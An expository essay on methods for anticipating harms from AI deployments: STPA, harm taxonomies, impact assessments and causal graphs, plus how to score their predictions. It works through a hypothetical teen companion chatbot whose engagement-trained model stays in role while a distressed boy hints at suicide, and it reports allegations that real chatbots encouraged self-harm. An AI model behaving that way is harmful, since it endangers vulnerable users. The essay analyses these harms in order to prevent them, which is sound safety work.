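# Anticipating the Harms of AI Deployments: Hazard Analysis, Harm Taxonomies, Impact Assessments and Causal Graphs

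## What it means to anticipate a harm

Harm anticipation is the attempt to identify, before an AI system goes into use, whom it may hurt and how. Safety engineers, academic researchers, public officials and the companies that build the systems all do some of this work, to inform people who can still act, such as a designer who can change the product or a regulator who can forbid it. The practice is much older than AI. Nancy Leveson (2026) wrote in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old. She argued that their assumptions about accidents are no longer complete, now that so much depends on computers and the people who work with them.

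Harm from a companion chatbot can be harder to recognize than harm from a boiler explosion. It can build up over months, through conversations that each look harmless, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it occurred. Anyone comparing predictions with events therefore needs terms precise enough for counting harms.

### A companion chatbot open to adults and teenagers

A hypothetical start-up with 80 employees runs a phone app that lets users chat with artificial characters for company. The app admits anyone who enters an age of 13 or above, without checking it. About one million of its five million users say they are under 18. Most people use the app for play, such as acting out film scenes or rehearsing an awkward conversation. A minority return to the same character every night and regard it as a friend or partner.

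Users write most of the characters. A character consists of a name, a picture and a page of instructions. The app gives the instructions to a language model along with the conversation so far. It also stores notes from earlier chats so the character's replies can refer to them. If the user doesn't write for a day, the app sends a notification worded as if the character missed them.

The app makes money from advertisements in the free version and from a monthly subscription that adds longer memory and a voice. Both sources grow with the time people spend in the app, so the product team works to a target of minutes per user per day. Revenue does not cover the cost of computing, and investors pay the difference.

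The operator started with a language model that another developer had trained on a vast range of text, and trained it further on role-play dialogues. In the last round of training, it rewarded replies if users had rated them highly or had kept talking afterwards.

The operator relies for protection on an automatic filter that checks one message at a time, blocks sexual content on accounts registered to minors and displays a crisis-line number when a message mentions suicide. Users can report a conversation, and contractors read the reports within about two days. Parents see nothing. The app store bases its age rating on the operator's answers to a questionnaire. The operator can replace the model or close the service at any time.

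Many of these features have real counterparts. Character.AI, founded in 2021, let people chat openly with largely user-made characters (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Its bankruptcy documents show that it was still using up its cash when it went bankrupt (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). The makers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025, *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*). The same paper cites a 2025 estimate by Common Sense Media that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month.

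The details of the example come from hindsight. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, which she attributed to his long and intimate exchanges with its chatbots. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company has since faced several suits from families whose children died by suicide or harmed themselves. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) the company announced its bankruptcy, mentioned legal and regulatory headwinds, and warned that the platform would close unless it received a workable bid. Anyone who analyses such an app today already knows which harms to look for. Applying a method to it can show what the method produces, but gives no evidence that the method would have helped anyone foresee those harms in 2021.

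### Harm, hazard, cause and risk

Suppose a 15-year-old user of the app has stopped seeing his friends. One night he writes to his character, indirectly, that he does not want to go on living. The filter does not catch the phrase, the character's replies stay in role and keep the conversation going, and nobody else knows. Later that night he injures himself.

The injury is the harm, provided that the app made a difference. A *harm* leaves a person or group worse off than they would have been without the system, or with a better-designed one. Knox and colleagues use this comparison for AI companions. If the boy would have injured himself in the same way without the app, and also with the most careful app imaginable, the injury would be just as terrible, but the app would not have harmed him.

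Definitions of harm differ in scope. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counts psychological harm as harm to health and adds violations of human rights. The broader definition matters for AI companions, because a boy who has only lost his friends has no injury that a doctor could find.

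A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions. Here, the hazard is that a user in danger is confiding in a character while nobody who could help knows. This could happen on a hundred nights without leading to harm. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a manual for a hazard analysis method, gives the example of a chemical plant that releases toxic material on a day when the wind keeps it away from people, so the hazard occurs but nobody is harmed. The handbook also requires that a hazard be a state the designers never want. Being in flight is not a hazard for an aircraft, even though it could crash, because aircraft are meant to fly. By the same reasoning, "a teenager is talking to the chatbot" is not a hazard in an app that admits teenagers, and someone who thinks it is one disagrees with the decision to admit them.

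A *cause* explains how the system got into the hazardous state. Here, the causes include the filter's failure on that one phrase and a round of training that rewarded whatever kept users talking. Leveson and Thomas list confusing hazards with their causes as a common mistake. An analyst who writes down "the filter fails" as the hazard will improve the filter, but may never ask what happens when the filter works and the boy swipes the crisis number away.

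*Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. ISO/IEC break the probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can do harm, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. For the app, that means how many users in danger confide in characters, how often a reply makes matters worse, and how often a friend or parent steps in. Small probabilities matter at this scale, because a harm that affects one user in a million each year will affect about five of the app's five million users annually.

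*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) quotes another definition of risk, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", from a leading standard. Under that definition, an operator whose objective is growth could fill its risk register with lawsuits and bad press and omit the harm to the boy.

### What a test of the model leaves out

Developers commonly test a language model by feeding it prompts and grading the replies. These tests are cheap and repeatable, and they catch some harms. If a model gives advice to starve, for example, a tester has a fair chance of finding it. The boy's case is harder to catch because "I'm here, tell me more" is a good reply to an adult who has had a bad day, and a grader would pass it. The danger depends on who is reading the reply, how many such nights came before, and whether anyone else is listening, and the tested text contains none of this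 information.

The text of the conversation doesn't show how the operator's organisation works either. A report about the conversation waits two days for a contractor, and the product team's target favours the long nightly sessions that a safety team would want to shorten. A harm that arises from a technical system together with the people, organisations and institutions around it is a *sociotechnical harm*. Perset and Aranda cover such cases by locating AI hazards in a system's design, training and operating context as well as in its model. The analysis also needs to include predictable rule-breaking. ISO/IEC ask designers to consider misuse that follows from readily predictable human behaviour, including children's, so the operator is responsible for considering the 11-year-old who types "13" at sign-up.

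*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a related criticism of recent safety work on the most advanced AI models. It concerns the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. In older industries, a safety case covers decisions from the start of design to the end of service. The paper argues that AI safety cases rely too much on a developer's failure to find problems at release. Aerospace engineers can point to the design decisions that made a crash unlikely, rather than inferring that a plane is safe because it did not crash in tests.

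The comparison with aircraft engineering is fair, but it overstates what anyone can currently do for a chatbot. Aircraft engineers know in great detail why a wing holds, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how a teenager comes to depend on an AI companion. An analyst is therefore right to look beyond the model, but has much less knowledge to work with than an aircraft engineer does.

### Four families of method

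System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the losses that stakeholders refuse to accept and a map of who controls what. It produces a list of control actions that would be unsafe in some context, with scenarios for how each could occur. A harm taxonomy draws on past cases, research and expert judgement to classify the kinds of harm that AI systems may cause. An impact assessment starts with an organisation's account of what it plans to do and to whom, and produces a document that states the expected effects before the system goes into use. A trait-cause-effect graph is a diagram of one trait of a system, such as an AI companion's lack of a natural end to the relationship, with arrows from possible causes to the trait and from the trait to harmful effects.

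Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They class taxonomies as a way of identifying risks, and STPA and causal mapping, a relative of the trait-cause-effect graph, as ways of analysing them. The division is loose in practice because, as Leveson and Thomas note, the later steps of STPA may turn up hazards that nobody listed at the start. Koessler and Schuett sensibly advise companies to use several techniques in each situation, but this leaves open which ones are worth using.

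### Hits, misses and false alarms

One can reduce each output to a list of predicted harms and compare the list with what happened. A *hit* is a predicted harm that occurred, a *miss* is an unpredicted harm that occurred, and a *false alarm* is a predicted harm that did not occur.

Say that analysts predict 20 harms for the companion app. Over the following three years 10 harms occur in all, and 6 of those were on the list. The analysts have 6 hits, 4 misses and 14 false alarms. Two fractions describe their record:

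- hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses) = 6 ÷ 10 = 60%
- precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) = 6 ÷ 20 = 30%

The hit rate is the share of actual harms that were on the list, and precision is the share of listed harms that happened. Analysts can't also get credit for correctly leaving harms off the list, as a weather forecaster can for correctly predicting dry days, because the harms that nobody predicted and that never happened can't be counted. Both measures also count kinds of harm and weight them equally, so overlooking a death lowers the hit rate no more than overlooking an annoyance.

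Listing more harms raises the hit rate, even when the harms are chosen at random. Suppose an app could cause 100 distinct harms, of which 10 will occur. A random list of 20 will include 2 of those 10 on average, a hit rate of 20%, while a random list of 80 will include 8, a hit rate of 80%. Precision, the share of listed harms that occur, averages 10% for both lists. The analysts with 6 hits from 20 entries did three times as well as a random list of the same length.

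Vagueness is worse because it can make both measures misleading at once. Suppose the analysts replaced their 20 entries with five headings: psychological harm, harm to relationships, harm to privacy, financial harm, and harm to minors. All 10 harms that occur would probably fit under some heading, and each heading would probably match at least one harm. The hit rate and the precision would then both be 100%, but the operator would have learned nothing about what to change. Knox and colleagues draw on a list of fundamental harms that includes "reduced emotional well-being", which on its own would match nearly any complaint about a companion. They make it specific by placing it at the end of a causal path that starts from a particular trait. Leveson and Thomas also warn against wording hazards vaguely. Analysts who wrote that an aircraft "experiences an unsafe state" struggled with the rest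 of the analysis and missed important cases.

So the two fractions are meaningful only if the entries specify the affected group, the effect and the period before anyone knows the outcome. They also depend on who keeps the record, because a predicted harm that occurs but goes unreported will be counted as a false alarm. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents draws on news reports, and *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that the monitor's cases are probably only a subset of those worldwide.

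A prediction can also fail because somebody acted on it. Suppose the operator read the list of 20 predicted harms before launch and removed the causes of 5 that would otherwise have occurred. If the operator had ignored the list, 15 harms would have occurred and the analysts would have predicted 11 of them, for a hit rate of 73% and a precision of 55%. Instead, 10 harms occurred and the analysts predicted 6 of them, so their hit rate is 60% and their precision is 30%. The 5 most useful predictions are counted as false alarms, along with the predictions that were simply wrong.

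Something like this may be happening with Character.AI. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that in 2025 its chatbots produced replies encouraging users to starve and injure themselves. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) could not reproduce the behaviour and reported that the company had since added safety measures. An evaluator who started observing in October 2026 might mark a prediction of such replies as a false alarm, while one who started in 2025 would mark it as a hit if the allegations are true. A single reporter's failed attempt is thin evidence that the new measures work, because it fits equally well with the behaviour always having been rare.

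Records of hazards provide some of the evidence that a count of harms misses. Perset and Aranda class near misses, events that could have led to an incident, as AI hazards. If the app's logs contain forty nights on which a user in danger confided in a character and a parent happened to walk in, the predicted hazard was real even though nobody was harmed. But once a redesign has removed the hazardous state, the operator's later logs will look the same whether the analysts were right or wrong, so the evidence has to come from the period before the change or from a similar app whose operator never made it.

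## How system-theoretic process analysis works

STPA is based on the idea that accidents come from inadequate control. A part may break with nothing to make up for it, or every part may work as designed but interact with the others in a way that nobody planned for. Leveson and Thomas give the example of car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The motion of the ferries triggered the device in parked cars, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks had dragged the cars ashore.

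### Accidents without a broken part

Leveson and Thomas's account of the loss of the Mars Polar Lander follows the same pattern. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs registered a landing. Unfolding the legs during the descent produced a brief false signal. Such signals were normal, but the software's requirements didn't mention them. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) adds that the safety assessment missed this gap because it relied on methods for finding failures.

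Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a property of the whole system. Even if every airline flew sound aircraft with good pilots, there would be chaos if they all tried to land in Chicago at 5 pm. Air traffic control keeps them apart. In STAMP, control also includes mechanical locks, maintenance procedures, laws, insurance contracts and company culture. This broad definition suits a companion chatbot, because the message filter and the product team's target for minutes of use per day both affect what happens to a user.

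Two older methods focus on failures. In fault tree analysis, the analyst chooses an undesired event and works backwards to the combinations of faults that would produce it. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) explains this method for NASA's engineers. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst takes each component in turn, asks how it could fail and follows the effects forwards.

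Suppose the companion app's operator draws a fault tree for the event "a user in danger gets no offer of outside help". The event occurs if the filter misses the user's message and, in addition, either nobody reports the conversation or a contractor reads the report too late. The tree has two minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of faults that suffice for the event. If the filter misses 10% of such messages, 95% of the conversations go unreported, and contractors read the report too late in another 4%, the probability of the event is:

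0.10 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.099

This result lets the operator see that halving the filter's miss rate would halve the danger, while faster contractors would barely change it. But the multiplication is valid only if the filter's misses are independent of whether anyone reports the conversation, which is doubtful if the filter and a person who might report it can both miss the same indirect phrase. The tree also omits the model that keeps a boy talking because its training rewarded long conversations. An analyst looking for failures may not think of it, because the model is doing what its makers trained it to do. Stamatelatos and colleagues allow human and software errors in a fault tree, so the analyst could add this behavior. They also warn that a tree covers only the faults its analyst considers realistic.

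Leveson and Thomas also object to the probabilities, because software and people do not fail at random at a steady rate. STPA therefore produces none. They report that it has found more scenarios than the older methods in every comparison, but an operator who has forty scenarios and can afford three repairs can rank them only by the severity of the losses. NASA's history suggests that doing without probabilities is risky. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave such a low chance of success that the agency turned away from quantified risk and relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, it recognised the importance of probabilities only after the Challenger accident in 1986.

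### Step 1: losses, boundary and hazards

An STPA begins with the stakeholders, who name the losses they refuse to accept. These can go well beyond injury. Kim (2025), in *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, listed burnout among medical staff and damage to a hospital's reputation alongside harm to patients. A loss should not mention a cause, so "death through filter failure" would be a mistake. For the companion app, two losses are enough to show the procedure:

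- L-1: A user dies or suffers a serious injury.
- L-2: A user loses close relationships with family or friends.

Next, the analyst draws the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts over which the designers have some control. Here the boundary includes the app, its users and the operator's staff. Parents and school friends are outside it because the operator does not direct them, even though they may determine how a user's bad night ends.

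The analyst then lists the hazards and notes in brackets which losses each can lead to:

- H-1: A user in danger of self-harm is confiding in a character while nobody who could help knows. [L-1]
- H-2: A minor is chatting with characters through hours needed for sleep, school or friends. [L-1, L-2]

Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, since gaps are harder to spot in a long list. Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint. H-1 becomes the constraint that whenever a user in danger confides in a character, someone who can help must know. A constraint can also cover what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For example, if a minor chats through the night, the operator must detect it and act.

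Both constraints can be met in more than one way. For example, the person who knows could be a parent, a counsellor employed by the operator or a friend whom the user named at sign-up. Leveson and Thomas leave the choice open at this stage because deciding early tends to hide better solutions.

### Step 2: the control structure

The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. A *controller* is a person, organisation or machine that acts on something else, the *controlled process*, through *control actions* and learns about the results through *feedback*. Each controller also has a *process model*, which is its picture of the state of things. For a person, this is what they believe. The lander's process model indicated that the craft had landed while it was still falling.

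Diagrams of this kind place the controllers with the most authority at the top. Kim's diagram runs from the patient up through clinicians and hospital managers to regulators. The table below shows the same kind of structure for the companion app. The regulator is outside the system boundary but belongs in the structure because its rules bind the operator.

| Controller | Controlled process | Control actions | Feedback |
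|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Executives | Issues rules, imposes fines | Complaints, the company's own reports |
| Executives | Product team | Set the target for minutes per user per day, approve new models | Revenue, number of users |
| Product team | Language model and filter | Chooses what training rewards, adjusts the filter, schedules notifications | Minutes per day, user ratings |
| Language model | User | Replies in role, steps out of role to offer help | The user's messages, notes from earlier chats |
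| User | Character | Writes its instructions, sends messages, closes the app | The character's replies |

An entry in the table means only that the design provides a way to send the instruction or the information. Executives may still ignore a rule, and a user may still ignore an offer of help.

The user and the model each control the other. This looks odd because control, as Leveson and Thomas use the term, involves authority and purposeful decisions, and a chatbot has no authority over anyone. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) found that the role of an AI system can depend on how people use it. In one of its cases, a program warns doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis. The program is an adviser if doctors may disregard the warning, and in effect a controller if the hospital requires them to follow it. Similarly, a chatbot character is under the user's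 control when an adult directs a film scene with it. It is harder to say the user is in control when a lonely 15-year-old stays up because the character asks him to. Misclassifying a link between user and model usually does little damage because, as Leveson and Thomas point out, an analyst who mistakes a control action for feedback will meet the same problem again in step 4, when looking for missing or delayed feedback.

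Some faults are visible as soon as the table is made. The product team decides what the model learns to do, but neither of the two kinds of figures it receives would change if a user were in despair. Contractors read reports from distressed users but have no channel for reporting to the product team. Rismani and colleagues found that feedback between teams was commonly missing in their case studies, for instance between the people who collect a dataset and those who later train a model on it.

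### Step 3: unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analyst takes each control action and asks when it would lead to a hazard. Each such case is an *unsafe control action*, which has five parts: the controller, the type of error, the control action, the context and a link to the hazard. For example, the product team (controller) continues for too long (type) to reward long conversations in training (control action) while minors are chatting through the night (context) [H-2] (link to the hazard). The context matters most, because an action that was dangerous in every context would not have been included in the design.

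A controller can make four types of error. It can fail to provide an action that the situation requires, or provide one that does damage. It can also provide the right action too early, too late or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. The table applies all four to one action of the language model, stepping out of role to offer help.

| Control action | Not providing it leads to a hazard | Providing it leads to a hazard | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
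|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model steps out of role to offer help | UCA-1: The model does not step out of role when a user hints at wanting to die. [H-1] | UCA-2: The model steps out of role but gives only a phone number when the user has already said he will not call. [H-1] | UCA-3: The model steps out of role several nights after the user's first hint. [H-1] | UCA-4: The model goes back into role after one message while the user is still in danger. [H-1] |

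The last column applies to offering help because that action can go on for some time. Kim left the column empty when the action was a hospital's computer staff creating an alert for a laboratory test, because they either create the alert or don't.

Leveson and Thomas state that the four types are provably complete. This is believable, but it applies only to the column headings. The contexts listed under them come from the analyst's knowledge of users, so there is no proof that they are complete. An analyst who had never heard of a teenager refusing to ring a crisis line would not have written UCA-2.

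The context has to describe the actual situation rather than how the controller interprets it. "The model stays in role when it wrongly classes the message as part of a story" is a poor entry because it assumes one cause of the unsafe action and leaves out the others. Analysts also keep an entry when a safeguard already exists. UCA-1 stays on the list despite the app's filter because STPA assumes the worst case, in which the filter misses the message.

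Each entry then becomes a constraint on its controller. UCA-4 becomes the constraint that the model must not go back into role while the user is still in danger. This is more precise than anything in step 1, but it is difficult to satisfy because the model would need some way to tell when the danger has passed.

### Step 4: loss scenarios

In the last step, Leveson and Thomas look for two types of *loss scenario*, which explain how harm could come about. The first type explains why a controller would take an unsafe control action. The controller may have broken down, followed a bad rule, received a harmful instruction from another controller or had an inaccurate model of the situation. The second type explains how a hazard can arise even when the controller gives the right command, because the command never arrives or has no effect.

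**Scenario 1, for UCA-1.** A boy writes to his character that he would like to fall asleep and not wake up. The filter does not recognise the phrase. The model stays in role, because its last round of training rewarded replies that kept users talking, and users talked longer when the character did not interrupt the story. The product team has never changed that reward. Its figures show minutes and ratings but no signal of distress, so a boy who chats until three in the morning counts as a satisfied customer. Nobody who could help knows about him. [H-1]

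**Scenario 2, without an unsafe control action.** The model recognises the hint, steps out of role at once and offers to help the boy contact someone. He swipes the message away and opens a different character. The app keeps separate notes for each character, so the new one starts with no record of what he wrote a minute ago, and he does not repeat it. [H-1]

Only the filter can be said to have failed in scenario 1, but a better filter would not make the product team any better informed. Kim describes a similar problem in hospitals, where a changed drug code can disable an alert and the computer staff may take the lack of alerts as a sign that the rule is working. The app's product team could similarly be misled by silence from users.

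Both scenarios lead to new constraints. The product team must have a measure of user distress before it rewards long conversations, and a warning sign in one chat must carry over to the same user's other chats. The analyst links each constraint to the scenario it comes from, and each scenario to its unsafe control action (if there is one), hazard and loss. An executive who wants to drop the first constraint to save money can then trace it back to the loss it is meant to prevent, the death of a user.

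Leveson and Thomas consider listing single factors, such as "filter misses phrase" or "no distress data", the most common mistake in this step. Such a list would include most of the factors in scenario 1 without showing that they are dangerous together.

### Where judgement enters

Two careful teams could follow this orderly procedure and still get very different results, first because they may start from different lists of losses. Leveson and Thomas say that management, regulation or customers may supply the list. Rismani and colleagues analysed image generators used to draw storyboards for films, after eight interviews and a workshop with developers, other specialists and artists. Their six losses were creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. This list suits people who make storyboards, but it omits injury and privacy, so the analysis could cover harm to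 a woman whose face appears in a fake nude picture only under "reputation".

The companion app's two losses are open to the same objection. If teenage users added a third loss, that someone reads their private conversations without their consent, it would conflict with the constraint that somebody must know when a user is in danger. If the executives added a loss of revenue, shorter night-time sessions would become a problem. STPA has no rule for settling such conflicts. Rismani and colleagues argue that writing the losses down first at least makes an omission visible and open to challenge, which is true if the people who would challenge it can see the list.

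The choice of boundary matters as much. If the operator's engineers drew it around the model and the filter, the analysis would treat the target for minutes per day as a fixed part of the environment. Scenario 1 would then end with the training reward, and the analysis would give no reason to question the target that led to it. A wider boundary would include parents and raise the option of giving them some view of how their child uses the app. Rismani and colleagues placed their boundaries where the people they consulted said they could exercise control. This is practical, but people inside a company may regard a business target as beyond their control even when their employer could quickly change it.

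Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the vocabulary of control and feedback captures social influence poorly. This is a serious limitation for a companion chatbot, because the boy's attachment to a character is neither an instruction nor a report. The table of controllers can include what he and the character write to each other, but not what the friendship means to him, although that may determine whether he accepts help.

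Analysts also have to decide when to stop. Practitioners told Thomas that the step for unsafe control actions worked well but that writing scenarios felt "ad-hoc". *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023) quotes Leveson herself calling scenario writing "the usual 'magic' one that creates the contents of a fault tree".

Thomas's remedy is to write at least four scenarios for every unsafe control action, one for each place where the loop between controller and process can go wrong. For UCA-1 they would be:

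- The message clearly shows that the boy is in danger, and the model stays in role anyway.
- The boy is in danger, but neither his message nor the notes from earlier chats show it.
- The model steps out of role, but its reply never reaches the boy's phone.
- The reply reaches him, and he carries on as if the character had stayed in role.

Analysts then look for causes under each heading, both with and without a failure. An empty heading means the work is unfinished, but analysts can't tell from the headings whether they have found every cause. In the quicker version of the method, they ask experts, which took less than 15 minutes on one real project. Thomas also offers a slower version, in which they go through a controller's responsibilities, decision rules, beliefs and inputs one by one.

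Thomas lists 14 applications of the new procedure, from nuclear power to software, and reports that in every one it found critical scenarios that people had previously overlooked. This is evidence for the procedure, but it also means that earlier analysts had stopped too soon without knowing it, and the next refinement might find still more scenarios.

STPA now also has a formal standard, SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025). *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025) describes how practitioners from more than 47 companies wrote it over five years, and how it requires analysts to document a set of results for every part of every step. The standard may help a company show a regulator that it carried out the analysis properly, and an outsider could use the documented results to see where the analysis ended.

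*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes the four steps as a sequence, whereas Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to revise earlier steps as they learn more. The companion app example shows why this is worthwhile. The control structure lists notifications among the product team's control actions, but they do not appear in the table of unsafe control actions or in either scenario. An analyst who stopped here would have missed the notification that tells the boy, the evening after he stays away, that his character has been missing him.

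## How well system-theoretic process analysis finds hazards

Leveson and Thomas write that STPA has found every cause that the older methods found, as well as additional scenarios. In some comparisons, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only those using STPA identified its cause. If these claims are true, the only disadvantage of switching to STPA is the time it takes.

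The story of the withheld accident is hard to trace to a published study. One possible source is a 2013 comparison of methods by the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body of the electricity industry. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) cites the comparison as evidence from people who did not develop STPA, but doesn't mention a withheld accident, so the comparison may not be the source.

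Later papers repeat the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find. Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, cite five references for it. They then cite a comparison on a forward collision avoidance system that contradicts it, because FMEA found more component failures than STPA did, although STPA found more software errors.

### Comparisons with older methods

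In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) taught 21 engineering students to use STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis. The students worked in three groups of seven on software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used every method once and analysed every system once, so a strong group or an easy system could not favour one method. The students had two hours of training before each two-hour task. Each group then agreed on a list of safety requirements for the software.

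| Method | Average share of all requirements | Average share of all types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70.0% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 63.3% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 40.0% | 88 minutes |

STPA took 23% longer than FMEA, but its share of the requirements was 36% larger, so students using it were slightly more productive per minute. They did not find it significantly harder to understand or use.

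The first column, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call recall, probably measures only how long each method's list of requirements was. They define recall as the number of requirements from one method divided by the number from all three. The three shares add up to exactly 100%, but they would add up to more if two methods had produced the same requirement and the total had counted it only once. So either no two lists had a requirement in common, in which case STPA missed everything that the older methods found, or the total included duplicates, which is much more likely.

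The column for types of requirement, such as a missing input, a wrong output or missing feedback, is a better test of the handbook's claim. On average, the STPA lists covered 70% of the types found with at least one of the methods. At least for beginners, then, STPA did not find everything that the older methods found.

The comparison also rests on a small sample of nine group lists, three for each method. No one checked the requirements against things that had gone wrong in trains, cars or aircraft. A group that padded its list with far-fetched requirements would have scored better than one that listed only the important ones.

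Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compared STPA's findings with an existing risk model at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. The analysis covered a backup cooling system for the pool that holds spent fuel. If normal cooling fails, operators can use the system to replace water that boils away. The risk model contained 40 component failures, taken from an FMEA, and four operator errors. STPA identified all 40 failures and produced scenarios similar to the four errors.

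STPA described the human errors more fully than the existing model, which has a single entry, with a single probability, for operators who fail to recognise that they need the backup system or fail to operate it. In one of Koivisto's scenarios, an operator connects the pump to an empty tank because the instructions are wrong or the operator has misread the situation. In another, the operator makes the right connection, but air in the pipe wrecks the pump because nobody can reach the valve to release the air during a severe accident.

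Koivisto nevertheless concluded that STPA seemed to offer "little benefit compared to the added analysis time". STPA had little chance to do better on this system, which is simple and has no automated control, because its advocates expect the largest gains where software and people interact. The result supports the claim that STPA can find the hazards that older methods find. It can't show whether either method finds the hazards that matter, because comparing the two can't reveal a hazard that both missed.

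### Trials with withheld flaws

Two American regulators tried a more demanding test, comparing analyses with problems that had already occurred. John Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, was the lead author of the reports on both trials.

Fifty-nine staff members at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission attended seminars and workshops on STPA, where they analyzed descriptions of real control systems. Each system had flaws that its designers and reviewers had overlooked and that later led to incidents. Participants learned about these flaws only after finishing their analyses. They worked alone in one exercise and in randomly assigned groups of two to eight in the workshops. Thomas and colleagues report that every group found real flaws, and that teams of about four or more people produced the most consistent results.

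This is better evidence than a comparison of lists, because the flaws were real and the analysts could not work backwards from them. But the account of the exercises omits how many of the known flaws each group found and how many other problems the groups predicted that never occurred. Every system had a hidden flaw, so a group that expected trouble everywhere would also have done well.

The choice of systems also favoured STPA. Traditional methods had already failed on all of them, so STPA could only match or beat those methods. A fair trial would include systems that had accidents after an STPA, and would give a second set of groups the same time to analyse each system with FMEA.

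The NRC participants were enthusiastic about the method but cautious about relying on it. In their own section of the report, they noted that the agency had no criteria for judging an STPA's results or the competence of the people performing it. They asked for a trial on a real project, partly to learn how much the quality of an analysis depends on who does it.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a similar effort at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 FAA experts, along with others from NASA and from European, Brazilian and international aviation bodies, applied STPA to real aircraft systems and then learned which problems had appeared in service. According to the report, they found real flaws that independent teams using existing methods had missed. The main account again gives no count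 of hits or false alarms.

Most participants also believed that STPA would catch the automation problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice. Their opinion deserves some weight because most of them had worked in certification and safety assessment. But it suffers from hindsight, because by the time of the evaluation aviation experts knew why two of the aircraft had crashed in 2018 and 2019. Any analysis of a companion app after Megan Garcia's lawsuit has the same problem.

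The aviation experts also pointed out that if a company finds a new danger with STPA, it has little reason to tell a regulator that has no policy on the method, because the news could delay certification. Some of STPA's best results may therefore go unpublished, and the same is probably true of analyses that missed dangers.

### Too many results to use

STPA can identify more dangers than anyone has time to address. Elizebeth and colleagues studied planned passenger flights by electric aircraft that take off and land vertically, using a route between a London heliport and Silverstone aerodrome as their example. They identified 317 unsafe control actions, ranked them, and looked for the causes of only the 110 with the highest priority. This gave them 377 causal factors and 432 requirements. A second ranking reduced the requirements to 124, of which 56 addressed gaps in existing regulations,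 policies or procedures.

The other 207 unsafe control actions, 65% of the total, never reached the fourth step of the analysis. If they had produced requirements at the same rate, there would have been about 1,245 requirements in all. A small operator would have the same difficulty. The start-up has 80 employees, most of whom have other work to do, and the control structure for its companion app contains 12 control actions. If each could go wrong in all four ways, there would be 48 unsafe control actions, and Thomas's minimum of four scenarios for each would mean 192 scenarios.

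Koivisto ran into the problem even with a simple cooling system, and pointed out that it is worse for a finished system because the owner probably can't fix everything. Elizebeth and colleagues devised a ranking that combines the severity of the loss, the controller's place in the hierarchy and scores from experts. One of these scores is for how likely the action is to occur, so the ranking uses expert opinion to bring back the probabilities that STPA leaves out. There is no good way to avoid this, since somebody has to decide what to repair first.

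Ranking also affects how to score a prediction. Suppose one of the 207 neglected actions leads to a crash. The analysts listed it in advance, so it formally counts as a correct prediction. But they never worked out why it might happen or what would prevent it, so listing it did not make the passengers any safer.

### Applications to AI

Studies of STPA for AI have mostly examined whether analysts can apply it and whether the hazards they identify seem reasonable. None of the following studies tracked a system in use to see whether the predicted harms occurred.

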